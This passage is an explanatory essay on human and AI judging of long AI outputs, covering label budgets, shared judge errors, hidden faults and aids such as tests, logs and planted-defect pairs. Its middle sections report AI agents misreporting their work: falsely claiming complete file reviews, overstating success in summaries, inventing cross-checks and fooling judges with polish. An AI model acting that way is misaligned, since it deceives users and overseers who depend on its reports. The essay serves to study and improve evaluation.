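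A majority label hides how the votes split. A majority of three readers picks the popular response 92% of the time, so a network trained only on majority labels would learn a lead of about 2.4 logits and be too confident about how a single reader would choose. If a developer has paid for three votes, it is better to train on all of them.

A majority label also treats a 2–1 vote like a unanimous one. When all judges pick the popular response with the same probability p, the chance that a 2–1 majority has found it is

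p²(1 − p)/(p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²) = p

A 2–1 majority is exactly as reliable as a single label, because one vote on each side cancels out. A unanimous vote of three identifies the more popular response 99% of the time. In Lv and colleagues' data, 42% of pairs had a 2–1 vote, so the majority labels for those pairs were no more reliable than one judge's choice.

Extra labels don't remove a shared error, such as a common preference for reports with more headings.

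### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling many pairs once and fewer pairs several times. For comparing two models, the uncertainty in the win rate has two sources. Some prompts suit one model better than the other, and judges disagree about the same pair. If n is the total number of labels and k the number per pair,

variance of the win rate = (k × variance between pairs + variance between judges)/n

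The variance between judges is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is now the chance that a judge prefers model X's response. At an agreement rate of 71.4%, it is 0.143. For evenly matched models, the variance between judges and the variance between pairs add up to 0.25, so the variance between pairs is 0.107. The table shows the result for 3,000 labels.

| Labels per pair | Number of pairs | Standard error of the win rate |
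|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 600 | 1.5 points |

For a fixed budget, collecting one label per pair gives the most precision, whether the pairs are equally hard or a mix of obvious ones and ones where judges are equally likely to pick either response. Three labels per pair give the same precision as one label per pair with 54% of the budget. The calculation assumes that many judges share the work, so that no one person's taste dominates.

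The calculation also treats new pairs as free, which they often aren't. GDPval's 220 public tasks each needed a professional to write them and several rounds of expert review. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore ran each model three times per task and had three judges grade each result, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model without any new tasks. Agents can be expensive to run as well, and the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for one of its models. With the variances above, the best number of labels per pair is

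k = √((cost of a new pair/cost of a label) × 0.143/0.107)

If producing a pair costs the same as judging it, the optimal number of labels per pair (k) is about 1.2, so one label is still best. If producing it costs four times as much, k is about 2.3.

One label per pair is usually a sensible default for training too, since a reward model gains from seeing more varied prompts and responses. Pairs set aside for testing benefit from several labels each, because single labels make a good model look worse than it is. If all pairs were equally hard, a model that always picked the response most judges prefer would score 83% against single labels and 92% against majorities of three. Developers also can't measure agreement between judges with only one label per pair.

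A mixed design avoids most of these problems. With 3,000 labels, a developer could label 2,000 pairs once and another 250 randomly chosen pairs four times each. The 250 pairs would make a better test set and let the developer estimate the agreement rate. The number of 2–2 splits would also show whether more labels would help or whether many of the pairs are too close to call.

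## When judges cannot check the work

A larger panel more reliably identifies the response that most judges prefer, but that response may still be the worse one if it looks good and its faults are where judges seldom look.

### Quality and polish

A small change to the Bradley–Terry model separates what judges should reward from what catches their eye. Let q be the quality of a report as a judge would see it after checking everything, and let s be the appeal of its surface, such as fluent prose and neat charts. Then

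P(judge picks A) = 1/(1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + (s_A − s_B)]))

Suppose Report B is 0.4 logits better on quality, but Report A is 0.8 logits better on polish. A's net lead is 0.4 logits, so about 60% of judges pick A, the worse report. If the judges choose independently, a majority vote picks A even more often than a single judge does.

| Judges | Chance that the majority picks the worse report |
|---|---|
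| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

A larger panel averages out the judges' random errors, but it does not remove A's lead of 0.4 logits, which comes from the judges' shared preference for polish. If half of them liked polish and the other half distrusted it just as strongly, these preferences would mostly cancel and a large panel would pick B.

The problem would not show up in the usual statistics. The table assumes a large set of reports in which quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, polish has a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the two are unrelated. It uses the same approximation as the earlier estimates of how many comparisons a ranking needs.

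| Comparisons per piece | SSR | Correlation of scores with quality | Pairs in the right order by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .81 | .40 | 63% |
| 100 | .96 | .44 | 64% |
| No limit | 1.00 | .45 | 65% |

Collecting five times as many comparisons raises the SSR from good to excellent but hardly improves the ranking of the reports. Split-halves reliability would also rise, because judges in both halves of the panel favor polished reports.

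People who trust large panels often rely, knowingly or not, on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the two conditions seldom hold together. Voters who have seen the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are not independent. If we consider only cases with that evidence, the votes are independent again, but each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

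A panel can therefore be right on most pairs and still have a limit on its accuracy. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse report is more polished. One judge is right on 68% of all pairs. A panel of 101 is right on about 80%, because it gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Adding more judges of the same kind will not raise that figure.

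### How much a unanimous panel is worth

Researchers have measured shared error most directly in panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. Kohli then calculated how strongly the models' errors correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

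effective judges = k/(1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges had an average correlation of .391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel did no better than its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges.

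These texts were short, and a mistake shared by most of the 100 annotators would have been treated as correct. But the panel also gave only as much information as 2.0 independent judges on a test with pairs of model responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

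### What the finished work hides

Judges of agentic output usually see the finished files and the agent's own summary of its work. They may also have a record of every command the agent ran and every file it opened, but this can be far longer than the output. The table shows where each of five common faults would be visible.

| Hidden fault | Finished work | Record of the work | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
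| False citation | No, unless the judge opens the source | Partly: whether the agent opened the source, but not always whether it understood it | Yes, by comparing the claim with the source |
| Untested code path | Sometimes, to an expert who reads the code | Yes: which tests the agent ran | Yes, if the test uses that path |
| Skipped step | Rarely, and the summary may deny it | Yes: the step is missing | Only if the omission spoiled the result |
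| Side effect, such as a changed setting elsewhere | No, if it lies outside the files delivered | Usually, if the log covers every command | Yes, by comparing the whole system before and after |
| Omitted obstacle, such as a missing data file | Rarely, if the agent filled the gap with a guess | Usually, as an error message | Often not, because the output may still run |

False citations are hard to spot because the sources are usually real. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations in AI agents' answers to biomedical questions. Only 0.7% pointed to nonexistent sources, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The 15.9% figure came from an AI judge, and people without expertise who spot-checked some of the citations flagged fewer problems, so the true rate is uncertain. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found the same pattern in research reports by 14 models. The links worked and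 led to relevant pages, but the citations did worst on factual accuracy, which fell further when models searched more.

If 15.9% of the sixty sources in the report on water mains failed to support the claims they were cited for, that would be nine or ten sources. A judge who opened five at random would have about a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong, and only an 8% chance of opening the source of the main cost estimate.

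Skipped steps are easier to measure, because the record lists the files an agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems or to vet mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's memory, so every task was feasible. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

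| What happened | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

In this sample, false claims of a complete review outnumbered the reviews that covered every file, so at most 47% of all claims of a complete review could have been true. Agents that made false claims missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

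A judge may have to compare two of these reviews without the record, when one agent admits that it skipped four files and the other falsely claims to have read everything. The honest review looks less thorough, much as blank answers looked worse than wrong ones to the exam markers. Smyth and colleagues did not test which review judges prefer, but research on models trained to win approval suggests that such models can learn to appear successful instead of doing the work.

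Misleading summaries are common in everyday use too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 summaries that agents had given to real developers. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

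In one case, a user asked an agent to fix a database that was missing its tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured that they existed. The code looked sensible, but it discarded every instruction it was given because each began with a comment, so the user got the same errors after restarting the server. A judge could easily have missed the fault by only reading the code, but would have found it at once by running it.

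Obstacles that a report leaves out can be harder for a judge to find. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that analysed two historical texts. The agent reported working from the full texts, although the downloads had been cut short. It also reported cross-checking 30 items from one text and 14 from the other, but the code contained no such check. An AI judge that did not compare the report with the code gave it full marks on every criterion.

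*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines agent failures that users described online. Agents misreported their actions in 10.3% of these failures and misreported the state of the system they were working in in 3.2%. One user discovered only later that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files. The percentages cover only faults that somebody noticed.

Judges can catch some false claims of success by looking at the final result. In *RUIBench* (2026), two coding agents controlling robots claimed success in 82% and 71% of the episodes they had failed. A fresh AI judge that saw only the final images recognised 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of the other's. The agents had access to the evidence but did not use it properly.

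AI judges can make the same mistake when they rely on an agent's words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of the apps they were meant to change. On one set of tasks, agents designed to explicitly signal completion claimed success in 76% of their failures. AI judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

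### When judges prefer the wrong answer

The most direct way to test judges is to plant errors and see whether they notice. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each question and then inserted factual errors into one of them. Three people without special expertise compared each pair. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so about 63% of all their judgements were right and 19% were wrong. GPT-4o, when simply told to pick the better answer, was also right 63% of the time.

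These judges did far better than chance, but in more than a third of cases they still missed the planted errors or gave other qualities more weight, even though the errors were the main reason to prefer one answer. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily overlook a single false statement among many true ones and judge by the quality of the writing instead. A smaller test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gave a similar figure. People's choices matched an AI judge's correctness scores in 41 of 57 pairs (72%), excluding another 39 pairs that people called equal.

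Expertise helps, but doctors' choices reflect more than safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers to a medical question and scored both on several criteria. The table covers about 5,160 comparisons.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
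| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, when clinicians considered one answer safer than the other, they chose it 93% of the time. When the two answers differed on accuracy, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. The paper stresses that in 46% of choices the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other, but in most of those cases the two answers tied on harmlessness.

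The measure has a serious weakness, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who overlooks a wrong dose will both prefer the answer and score it as accurate, and one who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. The study can show when a clinician's choice contradicts their own scores, but not when their judgement is mistaken.

Its results for longer answers are more worrying. The clinicians gave failing scores for accuracy to 24% of short responses and 50% of long ones, although they tended to prefer longer responses. Across models, the correlation between clinicians' preference and accuracy was .62 for short responses and .01 for long ones. These correlations are rough because they come from only about a dozen models, which did not all answer the same questions. Still, they are consistent with the idea that preference becomes a poorer guide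 to accuracy when there is more to check.

Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but a clear and complete answer is often medically better. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since combining them improved the predictions much less than the sum of their separate contributions would suggest. The length-reversal test with lawyers is better evidence about the effect of length, because it changed length deliberately.

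### Citations as decoration

Citations make a report look trustworthy whether or not they support it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on the public site of the same name, where people compare answers from models with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers had a model check whether each cited page supported its claim and added the counts to a Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users seemed to reward both about equally.

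In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices between answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, but one that drew on a more varied set of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

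Experts may be less impressed by padding than the public is, but these results don't establish that because the two groups judged different questions and answers, and the analyses controlled for different things. Hou and colleagues also did not record whether the researchers opened the sources. A fair test would give both groups the same pairs and include citations known to be irrelevant.

Judges' explanations of their choices offer only limited help. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large set of human choices between model responses, about half of the written reasons used words related to correctness, rising to 55% for code and 62% for science and mathematics. Of all the reasons, 31% mentioned length or wordiness. But these short explanations can leave out what influenced a choice, and a judge who mentions accuracy may not have checked it.

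### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows that even in software, where a test can settle whether a program works, the test can leave a lot unchecked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of well-known open-source projects. They reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for real bug reports. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

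After adjusting for reviewers' strictness, METR estimates that reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code in ways the tests had not covered, and some did not properly fix the original bug.

The adjustment matters because the maintainers were strict. They approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. With so few patches, that baseline has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The models also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model dates from late 2025. The exact share may have changed since then, but current tests can still miss problems.

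*SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar gap in refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Every model it analysed would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks on tests alone, but did much worse when reviewers' criteria for maintainable and tidy code also counted. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns some of those criteria into separate tests. Each of its tasks comes with one patch that works but breaks a maintainer's requirement, and another that works and meets the requirement.

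Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that a test written for one fix may reject a different solution that works equally well, though METR found this for only one of the 27 bug reports it checked on that benchmark. An expert who prefers a patch that failed may still be right, so disagreement between a judge and a test does not by itself show which is wrong.

### The same argument in education

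Education researchers have debated for years whether agreement among experts can replace such a check. Supporters of comparative judgement argue that the final ranking reflects what a community of experts knows. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* calls this the "intrinsic validity" argument and objects that it depends on who counts as an expert, which its supporters rarely define. The paper adds that researchers have suggested how many judges and comparisons make a ranking reliable, but have no evidence on how many would make it valid.

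They also point out that it is odd to remove experts for disagreeing with the rest if the range of expert opinion is what makes a ranking valid. Removing them could do real damage when reports contain hidden errors. Suppose nine in ten judges prefer Report A, and one opens the source of its cost estimate, finds the mistake and picks Report B. Choosing A adds 0.11 to the sum used to calculate a judge's outfit, while choosing B adds 9. An organiser who removes judges with a high outfit may therefore remove the only one who checked the source.

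Jones and Inglis tested validity against outside measures and found "generally modest" correlations with established tests of mathematical understanding. They attribute this partly to the poor performance of the tests themselves.

That explanation is reasonable, because error in either measure lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

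If comparative scores have a reliability of .9 and a test has a reliability of .5, the two will correlate at only about .67 even if they measure the same thing. Errors that judges share can also produce a modest correlation. In the earlier example, where polish varied twice as much as quality, the scores correlated with quality at .40 to .45. A positive correlation shows that judges reward some of what they should, but we can't tell from it how much they also reward other things.

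A more revealing test is to check whether a skill that should not count affects the results. Jones and Inglis did this with open-ended mathematics tasks that pupils answered in writing. Scores on a numeracy test predicted how well answers did in the comparisons among both primary and secondary pupils, but scores for written communication did so only among primary pupils. The same method can therefore reward writing skill in one setting and not in another, so an organiser can't assume that a good result with essays or mathematics exams will carry over to AI reports.

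### Outside measures for AI outputs

Outside measures do exist for AI outputs, but each covers only part of the work. A developer can run code, compare a system's state before and after a task, trace a claim to its source, or count how many planted errors a judge catches. In the report on water mains, the cost estimate is easy to check, but it is harder to check whether the city should replace the pipes, because that depends on forecasts and priorities as well as facts. For a legal memo, the nearest thing to an outside measure may be review by a more senior lawyer with more time, who could share the first lawyer's blind spots.

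Some AI outputs are easier to check against outside evidence than school essays are. An essay has no test to pass, and a teacher rarely has a minute-by-minute record of how a pupil wrote it. With a record of which files an agent opened, a judge can catch a false claim that it reviewed everything, without assessing the quality of the review. But the parts that are easy to check may not be the ones that matter most, since a report can cite every source correctly and still recommend the wrong thing.

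Partial measures are still useful if they cover the faults that judges are likely to miss. Suppose a developer has forty ranked reports and an independent check of their main claims. If the reports near the top contain as many false claims as those near the bottom, the ranking is a poor guide to accuracy, however high its SSR. It may still rank the reports well by clarity and readability.

### When preference is the right measure

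Some comparisons have no correct answer apart from the judges' preferences, as when a company asks customers which of two writing styles they prefer. The Condorcet theorem does not apply here, because it requires one option to be correct independently of the vote. Disagreement in such cases reflects different tastes, and the company might do better to offer both styles than to choose one.

Usefulness can also depend on the person asking. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the user knows the intent behind a question, and they do not treat the preferred answer as objectively correct. When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena pairs, they agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement may have been users' mistakes, but some probably arose because the experts had to guess what the users needed.

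A judge's choice of the more useful response is harder to trust when the consequences of using it come later. A city official may rightly find Report A easier to use in a meeting than Report B, which is good evidence about how well A is organised. But if A's cost estimate is wrong, the official will change their mind when the bills arrive, and the recorded preference will still count as a win for A.

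## What helps judges of long outputs

Judges have limited time, but an organiser can change what they see and do. Most such aids make one kind of mistake less likely but risk introducing another.

### Test results, sources and logs

Judges make some errors because they have no time to check the responses, and evidence prepared in advance reduces these errors. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one correct and the other an incorrect attempt by GPT-4. Judges that could only read the code chose the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance, possibly because they preferred GPT-4's style. Letting a judge run the code raised its accuracy from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 38% to 72% for a stronger judge.

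Running code can reveal faults that careful reading would miss. In *SCCGBench* (2026), models wrote short programs that call web services, and the researchers ran each program with a dummy network that recorded where it tried to connect. The larger models produced a well-formed request 80% to 92% of the time, but no model reached the intended service in more than 3.8% of cases. This kind of test is safe, needs few resources, and gives results that are easy to show to a judge.

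That benchmark also shows how tests can introduce a new kind of error. One instruction asked only for the current weather at a location, and the model failed the test because it called a different weather service from the one in the original code. A judge who saw "failed" without the reason might reject a usable program.

People still disagree after running code, which shows whether a program works but not whether it is readable or pleasant to use. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers rejudged 470 comparisons, with up to ten minutes for each, and agreed on 83.2%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that votes split 60–40 or closer in 41% of the 66 model pairings it analysed from the BigCodeArena site. Detecting a 60–40 split with 90% probability takes about 260 votes.

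Judges probably need to be able to spot a bad citation without opening the source. Miroyan and colleagues found that citations contradicting the claim they were attached to had no significant effect on users' votes. But when Hou and colleagues analysed 169 choices by researchers, answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list were less likely to win. Readers can see that mismatch in the answer itself. Printing the relevant passage beside each major claim might make false citations as easy to spot, though neither study tested this. The organiser would have to choose which claims to cover, and judges may then neglect the others.

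The best test with people is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which online raters judged whether sentences in AI responses were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its output. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3%. The quotations helped these raters when the assistant's verdict, which they didn't see, was correct, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice.

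A record of an agent's steps should help judges notice skipped work and side effects, but it is long, and the agent's commentary can mislead them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a confident tone lowered people's odds of noticing a flaw in a model's reasoning by about 39%, with the strongest effect for omissions. Judges are probably safer relying on the raw commands, error messages and changed files, plus an index, than on the agent's account of them.

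### Splitting a long output into parts

Splitting a long response into parts is meant to prevent skimming, because a judge who receives only the cost section of a report has to read it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this on questions that were hard for GPT-5-mini. The model broke each question into subtasks and answered them, people answered those it had low confidence in, and the model combined the results.

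People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual searches. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, while the deception lay in how the AI behaved throughout it. The figures are rough because the test used fewer than 200 questions in total.

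Judges who each read only one section of a long report can miss contradictions between sections. If one section assumes that the city replaces 10 miles of pipe a year and another budgets for 5, two judges who each read one of them will both find their section sound. Combining the verdicts is also difficult. If Report A wins on layout, background and sources but Report B wins on the cost estimate, A wins a simple count three to one, even if its estimate makes it useless. A judge who sees all the verdicts and makes the final choice can avoid that, but this requires another reading.

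*RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluates AI research reports, uses a less drastic split. A model first finds the passages relevant to each question without assessing them, and an AI judge then answers the question. Human judges could use an index of these passages while keeping the whole report in front of them, but they might easily overlook a passage the index missed.

### A rubric as a reading guide

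A short list of questions can direct a judge's attention without determining the result. The judge answers the questions first, then makes an overall choice instead of adding up points. This should help mainly because people often don't check things they are able to check. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people made 400 choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and they chose the false one 68% of the time. When the researchers then asked people to verify specific sentences from the version they had picked, 85% of those who had preferred the falsehood answered correctly.

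AI judges also correct errors openly more often when told they have a duty to address them. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight models write court rulings after counsel had made a planted error. Telling the models they were obliged to deal with such errors raised the share of rulings that openly corrected them from 9% to 25%. The models rarely adopted the error with or without the instruction, so the improvement was in how often they pointed it out.

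Using the guide takes time, and judges may stop looking once they have answered its questions. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays*, warn that writing many comments can push judges from overall towards analytical judgement. About five questions with short answers seems a reasonable compromise, but none of these studies compared judgements of long AI outputs made with and without a guide.

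Models can write a rubric for each task. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write weighted criteria for a research question, rewarding it when those criteria gave the higher score to the report experts had preferred. This is cheaper than paying experts to write every rubric, but the model can also reproduce errors the experts share, such as a preference for reports with many headings.

### Matching judges to subjects

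Subject knowledge helps judges catch plausible errors, which can't be detected from the text alone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, of which 9 contained at least one error. Twice, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until they caught it making something up. These are anecdotes, but they fit the evidence on planted errors in the previous section.

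Specialists are expensive, so panels tend to be smaller, which gives each person's taste more influence. Rotating specialists so that several judge each output limits this. Specialists also may not share a common standard. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), pairs of human markers ranked essays almost independently, with an average correlation of .054. Adding similar markers would not have helped much until they had agreed on what the essays should show.

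### AI critiques

A critique can point a judge to an error on page 14 in seconds, but the judge may also believe it when it is wrong. When Jain and colleagues added the assistant's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations, raters got up to 86% right where the assistant was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Once raters had more practice, showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided the over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy.

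Critiques work better when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI recommendations to people reviewing court filings. The AI outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement. Reviewers caught most of its wrong recommendations, and the gains from its advice outweighed the losses from the errors they accepted. In the fact-checking test, by contrast, the AI was right on only about 60% of the sentences in question.

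For agentic outputs, the organiser seldom knows in advance which situation applies. One precaution is to have judges record a provisional choice before they see the critique, then let them revise that choice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it. Recording both choices also shows how many verdicts changed after judges saw the critique, and planted errors can show whether the changes were improvements.

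### AI judges and mixed panels

Schools already use AI judges on a large scale. No More Marking recommends that AI judges make 90% of the comparisons. With 20 comparisons per essay, AI judges compare each essay 18 times and teachers compare it twice. For a class of 30, the teacher makes 30 comparisons, which takes 15 minutes, according to No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class's essays*.

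No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on about 70,000 pieces by pupils at 177 secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Half of the disagreements involved scores no more than 15 points apart on a scale of about 300 to 700. Only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points, roughly two standard deviations. The company says that all the very large disagreements it has reviewed were human errors, such as a teacher undervaluing a good piece in poor handwriting.

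These results are impressive for school writing, but they come from No More Marking, which sells the service. The company also looked for mistakes only where the AI and a teacher disagreed, so it couldn't find mistakes they share. The 83% agreement is also harder to interpret than it looks. *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the company compares each teacher's decision with the AI's finished scale, which averages many choices. The company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* puts agreement between humans at about 85%. If that means agreement between two individual teachers, a precise scale built by teachers alone should match single decisions 85% to 92% of the time, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. The AI would then be slightly worse than a large human panel.

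De Vrindt and colleagues describe a way to combine AI and human judgments in which the AI's influence shrinks as human comparisons accumulate. A model predicts each essay's score from its text, and human comparisons then update the prediction. In a simulation, this cut the number of comparisons needed for a reliability of .70 by 15% to 41%. If the predictions have a typical error of 1 logit and the essays a spread of 1 logit, the prediction's weight in the final score falls to about 22% after 20 human comparisons per essay. By contrast, in a panel that is 90% AI, the AI's share stays at 90% however many comparisons the panel makes.

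Another option is to send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. In Jain and colleagues' study, this raised accuracy from 87.7% with AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the quotations. In Xu and colleagues' study, it added only 0.4 percentage points, because their model was about as confident when wrong as when right. With this method, people also don't review the AI's confident mistakes.

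AI judges can be consistent without matching human markers. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* tested three leading models on psychology essays from three British universities (761 essays by 125 students, according to the University of Cambridge, which led the study). When the models marked 100 essays again over five days, two of them gave identical marks at least 98% of the time and the third 84%. The models also agreed closely with each other. But their combined marks put essays in the same degree class as the human markers only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university.

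The models gave middling marks to the best and worst essays, and higher marks to longer essays with more complex sentences. Comparing essays instead of marking them could fix the first problem, since squeezing marks towards the middle doesn't change their order, but it would not remove the preference for length and complex sentences.

Human marks are an imperfect standard, and in the physics study the markers disagreed so much that matching their average meant little. People agreed much more closely in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), where nine of them scored 300 short responses and their scores correlated at .967 on average. Two small AI judges gave the same score three times running for 97% and 92% of responses, but their scores correlated with the people's at only .28 and .34, and human disagreement can't explain correlations that low. Both judges are old,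 weak models, so the results are weak evidence about current judges' accuracy.

### Why adding AI judges helps so little

Averaging can't remove shared errors, and strong AI judges seem to share more of their errors than weaker ones do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with trusted labels. They averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be right on

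0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08 ≈ 98%

of pairs. The real majority was right on 93.3%. The average correlation between their errors was .56, which makes three judges worth 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges this similar would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Adding weaker open-weight judges made the panel more varied, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two kinds made many of the same mistakes.

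Weighting the judges helps when some are less reliable than others. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each AI judge's reliability from the comparisons alone. But a judge that makes the same mistakes as the others will also look reliable. Kohli found that standard weighting methods, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel and one with independent judges.

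Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. When ten AI judges voted on 100 pairs, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant winner in 79% of trials, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation. Counting each pair as one observation is also the right method for a mixed panel.

### Planted-defect pairs

A planted-defect pair is a comparison with a known answer. The organiser copies a good output, adds one serious error to the copy, and asks judges which version is better. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, judges should choose the original.

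If judges who notice the error always choose the sound version, and the rest choose at random, then

share choosing the sound version = d + (1 − d)/2

where d is the share who notice. If the sound version wins 70% of the time, d is 40%, so most judges missed the error. A share below 50% would mean that the defect made the output more attractive, as an invented cost figure might if it replaced an honest statement that no data exist.

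The agreement rate can't show this, because it would be 100% even if every judge preferred the invented figure.

Researchers have mostly used planted defects to test AI judges and reviewers. They have planted several kinds:

| Source | Planted defect |
|---|---|
| *ProReviewer* (2026) | A conclusion that no longer follows from the result, an exaggerated finding, or a result that contradicts the conclusion |
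| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) | Small mathematical errors, false claims, broken reasoning or flawed experimental design |
| *BabelJudge* (2026) | Missing endings, shuffled sentences, altered numbers, deleted names or repeated padding |

Padding a response is a useful test because it makes the response both longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. *MAWILE* (2026) also makes changes that should not affect the verdict, to catch judges that react to any change. In one audit, it found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every violation of the required format but was much better at noticing unmet requirements, a difference that one overall score would have hidden.

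Errors inserted to test judges need to be checked. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* had models generate errors for 74 scientific papers and screened them before inserting them. When people audited 40 of these errors, they judged 33 to be real, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. If the other seven gave judges no reason to prefer either version, even a perfect judge would choose the original only about 91% of the time.

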